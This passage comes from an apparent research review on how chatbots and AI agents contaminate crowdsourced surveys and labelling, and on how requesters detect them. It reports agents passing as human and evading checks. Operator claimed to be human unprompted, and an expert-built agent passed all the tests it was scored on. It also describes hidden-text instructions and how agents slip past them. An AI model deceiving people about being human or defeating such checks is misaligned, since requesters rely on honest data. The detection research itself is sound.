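The smaller effect is also harder to detect. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a drop from 0.40 to 0.36 means recruiting about 23% more people. The increase can be larger because assisted answers may also widen the spread of scores. Simulations in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) put the increase at up to 30% when about 9% of participants cheat. Researchers who don't recruit extra people are more likely to miss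 a real effect.

Dilution leads researchers to underestimate an effect, which is the safer error. But by the same formula, machine-made answers exaggerate an effect whenever the experimental condition changes them more than it changes people's answers. If the warning moves the machine's ratings by one standard deviation, 10% assistance raises the measured effect from 0.40 to 0.46. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, warn that patterns in training data may cause models to answer differently from one experimental condition to the next. For example, a model trained on accounts of a famous experiment might reproduce its textbook result and so seem to confirm it.

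A study can find an effect where there is none if workers in one group use chatbots more than workers in another. Sehgal and colleagues found more assistance in longer submissions, so a group with more to read might use chatbots more. If 15% of that group get help with a reasoning test, compared with 5% of the other group, and help raises a score by 1.5 standard deviations, the first group will score 0.15 standard deviations higher on average, even if the extra reading did not affect anyone's reasoning.

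In surveys that measure an average rather than compare groups, machine-made answers can shift that average. Zhang and colleagues tested for AI agents on several marketplaces and also asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 among respondents recruited from MTurk and 0.86 among those who took the survey in person. When the researchers removed every submission that failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

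This shows that the flagged submissions changed the result, but the question was unusual. People who let software take surveys for them probably think it more acceptable than others do, so some of the high ratings may have reflected those people's real opinions. On a question about shampoo or taxes, the flagged answers might have differed less from the rest. Sehgal and colleagues cite two projections that point in opposite directions: the drop from 0.40 to 0.36, and an estimate by Westwood and Frederick that came out 2.3 percentage points too high with 4.4% assistance. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction, because they would have to know how machine-made answers differ from people's in each study.

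### Training and testing models on copied labels

A company that adjusts a chatbot to people's preferences often uses workers' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. It then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual design, the gap between two answers' scores depends on $p$, the share of workers who prefer the first one:

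$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Copied choices can distort this gap badly. In an invented example, 70% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, so the short answer should score 0.85 higher. But 20% of the workers copy a chatbot that always picks the long answer. The recorded share choosing the short answer falls to 56%, and the gap to 0.24. If 30% copy, the share falls to 49%, and the reward model gives the long answer a slightly higher score. The company would then train its chatbot to be long-winded. Workers who click at random can't reverse the preference. If 30% of workers clicked at random instead of copying, the share would be 64% and the short answer would still score 0.58 higher.

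Real chatbots are rarely so one-sided, but they do share some habits. Kohli also had the nine models choose the better of two AI answers, and their nine votes were worth only about two independent votes on that task as well. All nine models favoured the first answer, despite an instruction to ignore the order. A requester can cancel out this bias by showing the answers in random order, but that wouldn't remove a shared preference for long or cautious answers. The questions in this test had agreed right answers, so the results don't show how far the models' preferences differ from people's.

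The damage to testing is easier to demonstrate. Developers often judge a model by comparing its answers with human labels. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was an early paper to raise the question of what would happen if the workers supplying these labels were using models themselves. One result is that a model gets credit for agreeing with itself. Suppose model A agrees with people on 70% of items and model B on 74%, but workers copied 20% of the labels from model A. On those labels, A scores 100% and B scores 75% because it often differs from A. Overall, A scores 76% and B about 74%, so A ranks higher even though it agrees with people less often.

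Schroeder and colleagues found a large gain of this kind in their labelling experiment. They scored GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly applied themes. It scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. A Llama model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen Llama's suggestions. Neither model's answers had changed. The two models' labels also matched each other more closely (0.62) than either model's matched those of the unaided workers, so labels copied from one model would raise the other's score too.

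Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. This inflation was often largest for models from the same company. More accurate models scored too low, because they lost marks wherever they were right and the key was wrong. Test labels copied from an older chatbot could therefore hide improvements in newer ones.

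Some benchmarks openly use model-written labels. Kohli avoided the newer version of a well-known preference benchmark because models had supplied some of its answer key, which would have made a test of models circular. Researchers get no such warning when workers secretly copy labels from a model, and those who notice don't always act. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written answers in their data, six kept them without any special treatment.

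Copied labels can also end up in the training data of later models, which then write labels themselves. Studies of model collapse from 2023 and 2024 found that models trained repeatedly on model output lose the rarer parts of the original data. This happens partly by chance. If 2% of answers express an unusual view and a new model learns from 100 randomly chosen answers, there is a 13% chance that none of them express that view. The model then can't pass it on, and each further round of training can lose more.

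Crowdsourced data is unlikely to go that far, because fresh answers from people can bring a lost view back. Companies also train on model output deliberately, but they can choose and filter it when they know where it came from. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) warns that contaminated answers may feed back into future models. Of the 127 researchers who described their worries to Velutharambath and colleagues, 12 mentioned the training of future systems. These fears are reasonable, but they concern a slow process, and there is much less evidence for them than for the inflated test scores.

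### When an accurate machine label is good enough

Chatbots are often better at the job than crowd workers, in which case a requester might not mind machine-made answers. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in 2023 that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at labelling text, and models have improved a great deal since. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that inferred facts about speakers from what they said, a model found labels that human labellers had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who remarked that something didn't look vegetarian. Even *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), which is mostly about discouraging chatbot use, found that summaries it classed as machine-written kept more of the original's key terms than human ones did.

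The majority-vote example also supports the objection if the chatbot is accurate enough. The majority of five independent workers is right 94.2% of the time. If two of the five copy a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, that figure rises to 96.8%. If three copy it, the figure is 95%. Copying improves the result when the chatbot's accuracy is above about 90% if two workers copy it, and above 94.2% if three do.

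But a requester can buy the chatbot's label directly, usually for far less than a worker's pay, and keep the workers' judgments separate. If the requester uses the label from the same 95% chatbot and overrules it only when at least four of five independent workers disagree, the result is right 98.0% of the time. The workers catch most of the chatbot's mistakes, but only because they didn't copy from it. In practice the gain would be smaller, since some items are hard for both people and chatbots. *WhoSaidIt* protected this independence by showing labellers the model's answers only after they had given their own.

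Buying labels directly from a model has other advantages. The requester can pick the model, give it the full guidelines and check it against gold questions, whereas a worker may use a weaker free chatbot and paste in only half of the instructions. The requester also knows which labels came from a model and can leave them out when testing that model.

How much it matters that workers copy a model's answers depends on the task. For finding dates in documents or checking whether a review mentions parking, an accurate copied label is about as useful as one the worker produced, and the requester has mainly overpaid. When the task is to apply detailed guidelines on hate speech, a model may be more consistent than a tired worker, but it may also misapply the same clause every time. The requester would need some independent human labels to find out.

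An answer key for testing models needs answers that don't come from a model, even when every question has a right answer, because any mistake copied into the key becomes the standard for the models under test. The argument that machine-made answers may be accurate doesn't apply when the requester wants to know what people find offensive or which answer they prefer. A chatbot might predict the average opinion well, but it can't report what a particular worker thinks unless the worker tells it.

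Whether a machine-written answer is bad data can depend on what the requester wants it for. The task in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* was based on an earlier study that had asked people to condense scientific abstracts. A requester who only wanted good summaries would have been well served by a chatbot's. The original researchers wanted to see how people summarise, so even an excellent machine-written summary would have been bad data for them.

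## Checks inside the task that separate people from AI agents

Many requesters who want independent human judgments build checks into the task itself to tell which submissions came from people. A check has to catch agents without flagging many people, and the second requirement is easy to underestimate. If 50 of 1,000 submissions come from agents, a check that catches all 50 but also flags a third of the people will flag 367 submissions, 317 of them from people.

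### Questions that agents can answer

Attention checks rarely stop language models, which follow simple instructions well. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, note that chatbots arguably answer such questions better than people. Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, had OpenAI's agent Operator take a survey 100 times in March and April 2025. Every time, Operator passed a check that asked how often the respondent had done various things in the past year, including something impossible, such as riding a dinosaur to work.

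Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, tested several methods for Prolific on 125 of its workers and 125 runs by five AI agents. The attention checks caught only 32% of the agent runs and flagged 14% of the people. Most of the runs they caught were by an agent that Prolific had built itself. Gordon also tested pairs of questions designed to expose contradictions, such as asking twice, in different words, whether the respondent likes working in teams. These did no better, catching 30% of the agent runs and flagging 15% of the people. Programs that answer at random contradict themselves, but a language model can take its earlier answers into account. Prolific sells its own detector, so it has an interest in showing that the alternatives are weak, but these results agree with the other studies. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, researchers have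 treated careful, coherent answers as good data for two decades and can no longer rely on this.

Requesters can also ask whether the respondent is an AI. Operator answered that it was human in all 100 runs, although nobody had told it to. Agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity that Xu and Malkin tried often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) instructed nine agent set-ups to pass as human and ran each through a survey 40 times. Only one regularly disclosed that it was using AI. The question is easy to ask, but it mainly catches agents whose owners haven't anticipated it.

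Traditional CAPTCHAs can stop some agents. Operator could usually tick the "I am not a robot" box, but it was sometimes too slow to pass when it had to pick out photos containing a certain object. Anders and colleagues still recommend CAPTCHAs, because an agent that has to ask its owner for help can't run unattended on hundreds of surveys.

Audio and video can be harder for agents than text. The *Data Quality Hub*, a website where researchers post the results of such checks, describes one in which workers type four numbers shown one after another in a short video. An agent that views the page through occasional screenshots may miss some of them. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that cites their results, reports that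 98% of Prolific respondents and 17% of agents passed a video check, in a comparison that used 240 agent runs. *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive*, an account of an eating disorders laboratory's experience, also lists video tasks and online games among the activities that ChatGPT agents did differently from people.

Results for still pictures are more mixed. Operator easily recognised the Fanta and Target logos. A better approach is to alter a famous optical illusion. In the original Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of the same size look different because of the circles around them. Anders and colleagues' test used an altered version in which the two circles were unequal. Agents judged them to be equal, probably because they were giving the textbook answer. The *Brief Commentary* that introduced the "Cognitive Trap Framework" generalises this idea by building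 questions around the limits of models that process images.

In Gordon's test, none of the agent runs passed all three visual tasks, two of which were altered illusions. But 29% of the people failed too, which makes the set useless for deciding whom to reject. Rilla and colleagues used a single altered illusion, and the share of runs detected using it ranged from 0% to 43%, depending on the agent. A requester therefore can't assume that a picture puzzle will work because a similar one did.

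### Answers that are too good

Another approach is to test for things an agent does better than a person. An ordinary shibboleth is a question that only the intended group can answer. A survey of doctors might ask for a diagnosis to keep out people who aren't doctors. Martherus and colleagues use reverse shibboleths, which are questions that the intended group, in this case people in general, should get wrong. One asked for a short program in Fortran, an old programming language. Operator wrote a correct program in 97 of 100 runs and responded in the other three that it wasn't familiar with Fortran. It answered two other reverse shibboleths correctly every time.

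The same method was the least accurate in Gordon's comparison. The expected human answer was "I don't know", but 31% of the people gave another answer, and the questions caught only 47% of the agents. Several agents said "I don't know" more often than the people did. Gordon attributes this to models' training in expressing uncertainty. The agents' instructions to answer as a human would may also have contributed. The method's accuracy probably depends a lot on the questions, since almost nobody writes Fortran from memory but people do guess at facts that sound familiar.

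A hidden-text check works because software can read parts of a page that people can't see. The requester adds an instruction in transparent text, such as one to choose a particular unlikely answer. Anyone who gives that answer has probably used software to read the page. Some checks instead use a honeypot, which is researchers' term for a hidden question or tick box.

Whether hidden text catches an agent depends on how the agent reads the page. Anders and colleagues point out that an agent working from the page's code will find the text, whereas one working from screenshots won't. Operator seemed to read pages as people do, and neither a hidden instruction nor a hidden answer option caught it. In Rilla and colleagues' experiment, one hidden instruction caught five of the nine set-ups in every run and never caught the other four. The same sort of instruction hidden in other ways caught almost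 none of them. An invisible box that invited respondents to confirm they had read the instructions caught between 3% and 100% of runs, depending on the agent. A requester who tests a hidden-text check on only one agent could easily conclude that it always works or never works.

### How the work is done

People and agents can give identical answers but enter them differently. A person usually types a sentence letter by letter, with pauses and corrections, while an agent has the whole sentence ready before it enters anything. Operator pasted its answers into the text boxes even when Martherus and colleagues told it to type them.

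The Data Quality Hub counts an answer as typed if the page recorded at least one keystroke, no pasting and no sudden jump of more than 50 characters without matching keystrokes. A stricter version also requires a median gap of more than 75 milliseconds between keystrokes. A 75-millisecond gap is equivalent to about 160 words a minute, which very few people can manage. Zhang and colleagues' typing test also flagged an unusually even rhythm, but it allowed for autocomplete, which can fill in several letters at once. Typing records can also reveal people who paste in text from a chatbot, which is a separate problem from AI agents.

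Mouse movements can also help distinguish agents from people. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for researchers at a university in Vienna, notes that an agent's cursor may jump straight to its target. Gordon found that people made an average of 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made between 6 and 10. People's cursors also changed direction more and reached higher speeds. Together, these signs caught 94% of agents and flagged 4% of people. Gordon warns that no fixed number of movements works for every survey, because a page with one button needs much less movement than a page with twenty. A worker on a phone may not have a mouse.

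The slider test, which relies on much the same idea, was one of the weaker ones in Zhang and colleagues' study. A person dragging the handle often overshoots, whereas software can move it directly to the right place. But Operator had no trouble dragging sliders.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 combines several signals of this kind. It scores each session from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person), using the visitor's behaviour and other session data rather than the puzzle of a traditional CAPTCHA. The usual cut-off is 0.5. In Gordon's test, people scored 0.98 on average and agents 0.69, so many agents would pass at 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 caught 96% of the agents but also flagged 7% of the people. At 0.5, two of Rilla and colleagues' nine set-ups failed in every run and three passed in every run. reCAPTCHA v3 also didn't detect Operator.

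Researchers can also look for unusual patterns across many submissions. When Martherus and colleagues asked for a ZIP code, more than 80% of Operator's answers were one of three well-known codes in Los Angeles, Beverly Hills and Manhattan. Dozens of such answers in one batch would be suspicious, even though any one of them could be genuine. Rilla and colleagues compared their agents with 3,242 people on Prolific and found that the two groups differed most in what they wrote, such as the words they associated with "artificial intelligence", and much less in timing and ratings. Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an agent do a reading experiment. Its results closely resembled people's on the standard measures, but a classifier could still tell the two apart. Patterns across a batch are better for detecting a problem than for identifying which submission to reject.

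### Twelve tests, 211 people and ten agents

These studies used different surveys and agents, and few tested people the researchers had met. Zhang and colleagues' study is more useful because it put 12 tests into one survey. The 211 people tested in person took it, as did the three commercial agents and seven agents that independent experts had built to escape detection. The team also collected 893 submissions from seven online sources.

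The team called a test effective if fewer than 2% of the people failed it but more than 40% of the commercial agents' runs did. Five tests qualified:

- the typing test, which was the most effective;
- a reverse shibboleth in several parts;
- a hidden-text check with an instruction to choose a particular answer;
- a hidden-text check with an instruction to write something particular;
- the reCAPTCHA v3 score.

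The other seven tests included the attention check, a check for joke answers, a question that invited respondents to admit using AI, the tests with sounds and images, and the slider test. Some flagged hardly any people but caught fewer than 5% of agents. Others flagged more than 16% of people. Without testing people in person, the team could have mistaken a high failure rate on those tests for a large number of agents.

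Together, the five effective tests flagged every completed run by the commercial agents, and the typing test alone would have done the same. This was still true when the researchers gave the agents longer instructions that prepared them for these general types of test. When a person helped the agent, the tests flagged every run of Perplexity Comet, but only 97% of Manus's runs and 67% of ChatGPT Atlas's. A flaw in the survey's design may have lowered the last two figures.

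The tests caught all six agents designed by experts who had no access to the survey. The seventh agent, whose designer had full knowledge of the tests, never failed the four that the researchers scored it on, but it cost $6.23 to run for $1 in pay.

The next table shows how many submissions from each source failed the typing test and how many failed at least one of the five tests. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the sample sizes, show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one.

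| Source | Submissions | Failed typing test | Failed any of the five | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1–5% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3–10% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 5–15% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 7–16% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 6–21% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 9–22% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 13–28% |
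| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 32–51% |

MTurk was clearly worse than all the others. Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate or from those of Verasight, Connect and Cint. The order in the middle of the table is uncertain. Cint had only 76 submissions, so its true rate could be about as good as Prolific's or as bad as the Qualtrics panel's.

These figures don't estimate how many submissions came from agents, partly because people at home can do things that a research assistant in the room would discourage. Someone who looks up the answer to a reverse shibboleth or pastes in a sentence written elsewhere may fail a test without using an agent. The false-positive rate among honest people working at home may therefore be higher than 2.4%.

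The typing test flagged 37 of the 41 MTurk submissions that failed. On Prolific it flagged only 3 of 12, and the first hidden-text check flagged another 7. A requester using only the typing test would therefore have missed most of the suspicious submissions on Prolific.

The results also come from a survey with typed answers, but in many labelling tasks workers only click buttons, so the typing test would have nothing to measure. Zhang and colleagues added the tests one at a time, starting with typing, so their published totals don't show how many agents the other four would have caught together without it. A requester could add some typing, such as a short reason for every tenth item, but would have to pay for the extra time. However, a worker who labels hundreds of comments produces far more clicks and mouse movements than someone who takes one short survey, which might make unusual behaviour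 easier to spot.

### Why questions wear out

None of the five effective tests depends on an AI agent being worse at the task than a person. The reverse shibboleth and the hidden-text checks rely on things agents do better than people, and the typing test and reCAPTCHA measure how the respondent uses the page. Tests that depend on a weakness in AI stop working when a new model no longer has that weakness.

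Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, set out to collect questions that people find easy and AI models get wrong. In May and June 2026 they wrote 321 questions, each of which had defeated at least one of five leading models in four tries. The tasks included counting the mugs without steam in a picture and listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team wrote variants of each question, had four people answer each original with nothing more than pen and paper, and kept only those that at least three people got right. Further checks left 136 groups of four similar questions, 544 in all.

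By November the five best models, most of them newer, answered 96% to 98% of these questions correctly on a single try. That was better than the people, who had answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the team had picked questions that models had failed and most people had passed.

A typical question from this set, used as a check on workers, would flag a larger share of people than of agents running the best models. Suppose 900 people and 100 agents each answer one question, and the agents use one of the five best models. The question would flag about 83 people and only two to four agents. If the agents used the weakest of the 18 models tested, which got 68.7% right, it would still flag only about 31 of them. Asking more questions wouldn't help much with the best models, because people make mistakes too. If a person has a 90.8% chance of getting each question right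 and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 16 in a row right is 21%. The best model got all 16 tries in a group right 92.4% of the time, and the top five averaged 85.8%.

Pictures are the main exception. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. People did best on the picture questions and worst on those involving logic or arithmetic, while the models did the opposite. Extra reasoning doesn't help models much with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one Google model, the share of groups it got completely right fell by 42 percentage points for mathematical tasks but by 3 for pictures.

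A requester looking for a check question should therefore start with counting or reading text in images, but would have to test every question separately. In one group of four nearly identical spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same puzzle. It produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three together produced only 11. The researchers gave the models each image directly, without a web page to navigate, so an agent that works from screenshots might do worse.

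Checks on how the work is done have lasted longer. Pasting text exposed Operator in the spring of 2025, and typing still exposed all of Zhang and colleagues' commercial agents in a paper published in October 2026. One likely reason is that developers work on abilities customers want, such as reading a chart or counting the boxes in a photo, and few customers care whether an agent pauses between letters when it fills in a form.

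That advantage may not last. People who use agents for fraud do care how the typing looks, and developers may start to care too if ordinary websites block visitors that behave like software. Seven of Rilla and colleagues' nine set-ups never pasted anything, so a check for pasting alone, which had worked on Operator, would have missed them. Zhang and colleagues' typing test also measures speed, rhythm and the number of keystrokes, which makes it harder to pass. Hidden-text checks could stop working without anyone trying to defeat them. Criminals use hidden instructions to hijack other people's agents, so AI companies have good reasons to train their models to ignore such instructions.

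### Varying the checks

The expert agents show how much it helps to know the tests in advance. All six that were designed without this knowledge failed, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should vary their tests and keep developing new ones. The same applies to gold questions. Kelly and colleagues similarly published only 112 of their exam's 544 questions, so that developers couldn't train models on the rest.

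Keeping checks secret also has drawbacks, because a requester who invents a new check for every task doesn't know how many people will fail it and may guess badly. For 64 of the 315 questions that Kelly and colleagues had considered easy, fewer than three of the four people gave the right answer. When the team asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. A published check may be easier to evade, but other researchers can try it on people and agents and report what they find. The Data Quality Hub depends on this, since it can compare marketplaces only if researchers measure the same things. Zhang and colleagues published their materials, so others can repeat the study, but anyone building an agent can also practise on the same tests.

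One compromise is to publish the type of check and its false-positive rate but change the exact wording, the hidden instruction or the obscure fact each time. This should work better for hidden instructions and obscure questions, which take a minute to write, than for typing tests, because every version of a typing test measures much the same thing. The requester would still have to try each new obscure question on a few dozen people. CloudResearch has taken the opposite approach by offering $50,000 in an open contest to test whether people can evade its mouse and timing checks.

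Using several checks at once also makes it harder to prepare for all of them. Every set-up in Rilla and colleagues' study failed at least one check, but different set-ups failed different ones. The set-ups cost between almost nothing (the electricity to run a model on the owner's computer) and $1.81 per survey, so an agent can be inexpensive to run and still fail a varied set of checks. Anders and colleagues similarly argue that each layer of defence can be imperfect as long as the combination makes automation expensive and unreliable.

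But false alarms also add up. In an invented example, five independent checks each flag 2% of people and catch 60% of agents. Rejecting anyone who fails at least one check catches 99% of agents but flags almost 10% of people. Requiring at least two failures catches 91% of agents and flags only 0.4% of people. Real checks aren't fully independent, since an agent that reads the page's code may fail both hidden-text checks and one that works from screenshots may pass both. So requesters gain more by combining different types of check than by using several versions of the same one.

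Requesters can move some of these checks into a separate, earlier task. Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting a broad group for a first study and then inviting only those who gave good data to the main one. For labelling, a requester could run a short paid task with several checks, followed by a long one with only a few. This would save the requester time on every later batch, and workers would see the checks less often. The long task would still need an occasional check, because a different person or an AI agent could be doing the work a month later.

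## Detecting and discouraging chatbot-written text

A person who passes every check for AI agents can still paste a question into ChatGPT and submit the answer. Because the clicks and mouse movements are human, the requester has to judge the text itself or look at how it was entered.

### The first estimates

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tried to measure how often crowd workers submitted AI-generated text. Around the beginning of June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, they paid MTurk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract of about 400 words into a summary of about 100. They expected this to take four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. After removing two duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

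GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, recognised only 6 of 10 summaries that the team had written with ChatGPT. The team therefore trained a classifier specifically for this task. The human examples were the original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed. The machine examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the task's instructions. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of texts held back from training, or 97% when the corresponding abstracts were also held back.

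The detector rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely machine-written than not. With a stricter cut-off of 98% probability, the number fell to 15 (33%). The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%.

The task page also recorded typing and pasting. The classifier did not use this record, so the team could use it as a separate check. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. Pasting alone was weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers had reused phrases from the abstract. But 13 of the pasted summaries had hardly any text in common with the abstract, and the classifier marked 10 of those as machine-written at the stricter cut-off. It marked none of the five summaries that workers had typed entirely. That is encouraging but weak evidence of a low false-positive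 rate, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still flag none of the five about one time in twenty.

A larger team led by the same researchers repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023 for *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. The team estimated that 33% to 35% of 161 workers had used a chatbot. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied and pasted text, and 9% of the rest. Those 9% could be false alarms or retyped chatbot answers.

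One of the team's estimates corrected for the classifier's errors. The standard correction is

$$\text{true share} = \frac{f - e}{c - e}$$

where $f$ is the share of texts flagged, $e$ the false-positive rate and $c$ the share of machine-written texts that the classifier catches. In the Prolific study the correction only moved the estimate from 33.3% to 35.4%. But the team had measured the error rates on its training data, and classifiers often do worse on new text. If this one had really flagged 10% of human summaries and caught 90% of the others, the true share would have been 29%. The method can give a reasonable estimate for a whole batch even when nobody can tell which individual flags are mistaken.

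The researchers had picked summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots, so a third was not a good estimate for online work in general. Later studies of more ordinary tasks on Prolific found lower rates. Two studies of typing records from the summer of 2025 found that 8% and 9% of participants used chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues found help from ChatGPT in only 1% of submissions, although 68% of the same workers had used it at least once. Self-reports can also sound alarming because they count workers rather than submissions. Stanford's business school describes a survey in which about a quarter of Prolific workers said they sometimes used AI for help with open questions, and fewer than 10% said they did so very often.

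### Judging the finished text

A text classifier scores each answer, and the requester chooses the score above which an answer counts as machine-written. A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer honest writers but misses more chatbot text.

Early general-purpose detectors did badly at any cut-off. OpenAI's tool detected 26% of machine-written texts, according to Veselovsky and colleagues. A year later, *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) concluded that Undetectable.AI, a service that rewrites AI text to look human, had made automatic detectors ineffective. Many answers to open questions were also too short for the detectors to analyse. The study's student judges identified the author correctly about 76% of the time.

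Detectors have improved since. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four of them on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. People wrote some of the passages and four AI models wrote the rest. Pangram, a commercial detector, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse on medium and long passages. It did nearly as well on passages under 50 words and on text altered by another rewriting tool, StealthGPT. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, became unreliable on both. RoBERTa, the free detector, was unsuitable for any decision with serious consequences.

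Jabarian and Imas recommend first setting the highest acceptable false-positive rate, then measuring how much machine-written text each detector catches at that rate. Pangram was the only detector that remained accurate with a limit of 0.5%. This comparison is more useful to requesters than overall accuracy, because a detector can be accurate on average and still wrongly flag too many people's writing.

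These results show that the blanket claim that AI text is undetectable is out of date, but they don't show how well Pangram works on crowdsourced answers, which are often very short. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the median answer to one open question was 12 words for ordinary participants and 31 for suspected chatbot users. Workers also mix their own words with a chatbot's, for example by typing a rough answer and asking ChatGPT to correct the grammar. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that detectors trained on purely human and purely AI-written text transfer poorly to such mixtures. The test also covered only AI models from 2025 or earlier.

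The 2023 studies found that a classifier built for one question can detect patterns that a general detector would miss. NORC, a survey research organisation, has built a detector specifically for survey answers. But a requester with a new question lacks training examples for a question-specific classifier, since nobody answered the question before chatbots existed.

Comparing answers side by side takes less effort and can also reveal such habits. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants they suspected of using chatbots, 16 named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153, who most often chose someone they knew, such as a dead relative. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 41% of the suspected users wrote more than one word, compared with 6% of the rest. A single answer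 doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, because some people really would like to meet Leonardo, but six people naming Turing in one batch would be stronger evidence.

Two researchers also rated how likely each participant was to have used a chatbot. Their ratings agreed fairly well, and 80% of the people they suspected had also come under suspicion for pasting or for admitting that they used AI. But they judged 11 other people suspected on those grounds to be genuine. Xu and Malkin think reading the text worked this well mainly because few workers were trying to hide anything.

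### Records of typing and pasting

A small script on the task page can log keystrokes, pasting and when a worker leaves the page. This evidence doesn't depend on the answer's wording, so it works for short answers and for new chatbots that no classifier has been trained to detect.

In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues report using such a script in three studies with 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. The script flagged anyone who had pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text to see whether they could have typed it. About 9% could not have, even though the studies included measures to discourage cheating.

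The flagged people did better than the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but answered questionnaires less consistently. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which may mean they were hiding their real one. This fits people who let a chatbot handle the hard questions and rush through the rest, but it could also fit people who get answers from one another. An early version of the paper called the flagged answers "AI-assisted", whereas the published version allows for "other forms of outsourced responding". The change is justified because a keystroke log can prove that nobody typed the text into the box, but can't show who or what wrote it.

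Xu and Malkin looked for a pattern closer to actual chatbot use. In July and August 2025 they ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 people in the United States, divided into five groups. Almost a third of the participants in the four groups that could paste had copied or pasted something, so a single copy or paste was not strong evidence of chatbot use. They instead suspected participants who had both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. To catch workers who give the chatbot a screenshot and therefore copy nothing, they also suspected anyone who pasted at least once for every open question. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI.

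| Group | Marketplace | Participants | Suspected of using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, asked not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five-minute survey | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The gap between the marketplaces is far too large to be due to chance. Chatbots may not explain all of it, though, since 41% of the MTurk participants in the ordinary survey had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together. The rules' error rates are also unknown. Xu and Malkin devised the rules after inspecting these same responses, and could not find out who had really used a chatbot.

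Other behaviour was less informative. Counting how often people left the page identified suspected users with 79.9% accuracy, only slightly better than the 77% achieved by classifying everyone as a non-user. Suspected users took a median of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Prevalence and Prevention*, by contrast, workers who admitted using a chatbot spent 21.9% less time on their summaries. A requester who discards only the fastest answers would therefore miss many chatbot users.

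Asking workers whether they used AI doesn't identify many users either. All five suspected users on Prolific denied using AI, even though Xu and Malkin had promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. In the summarising experiments on Prolific, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it. The signs were an impossibly fast finish or leftover text from ChatGPT's website.

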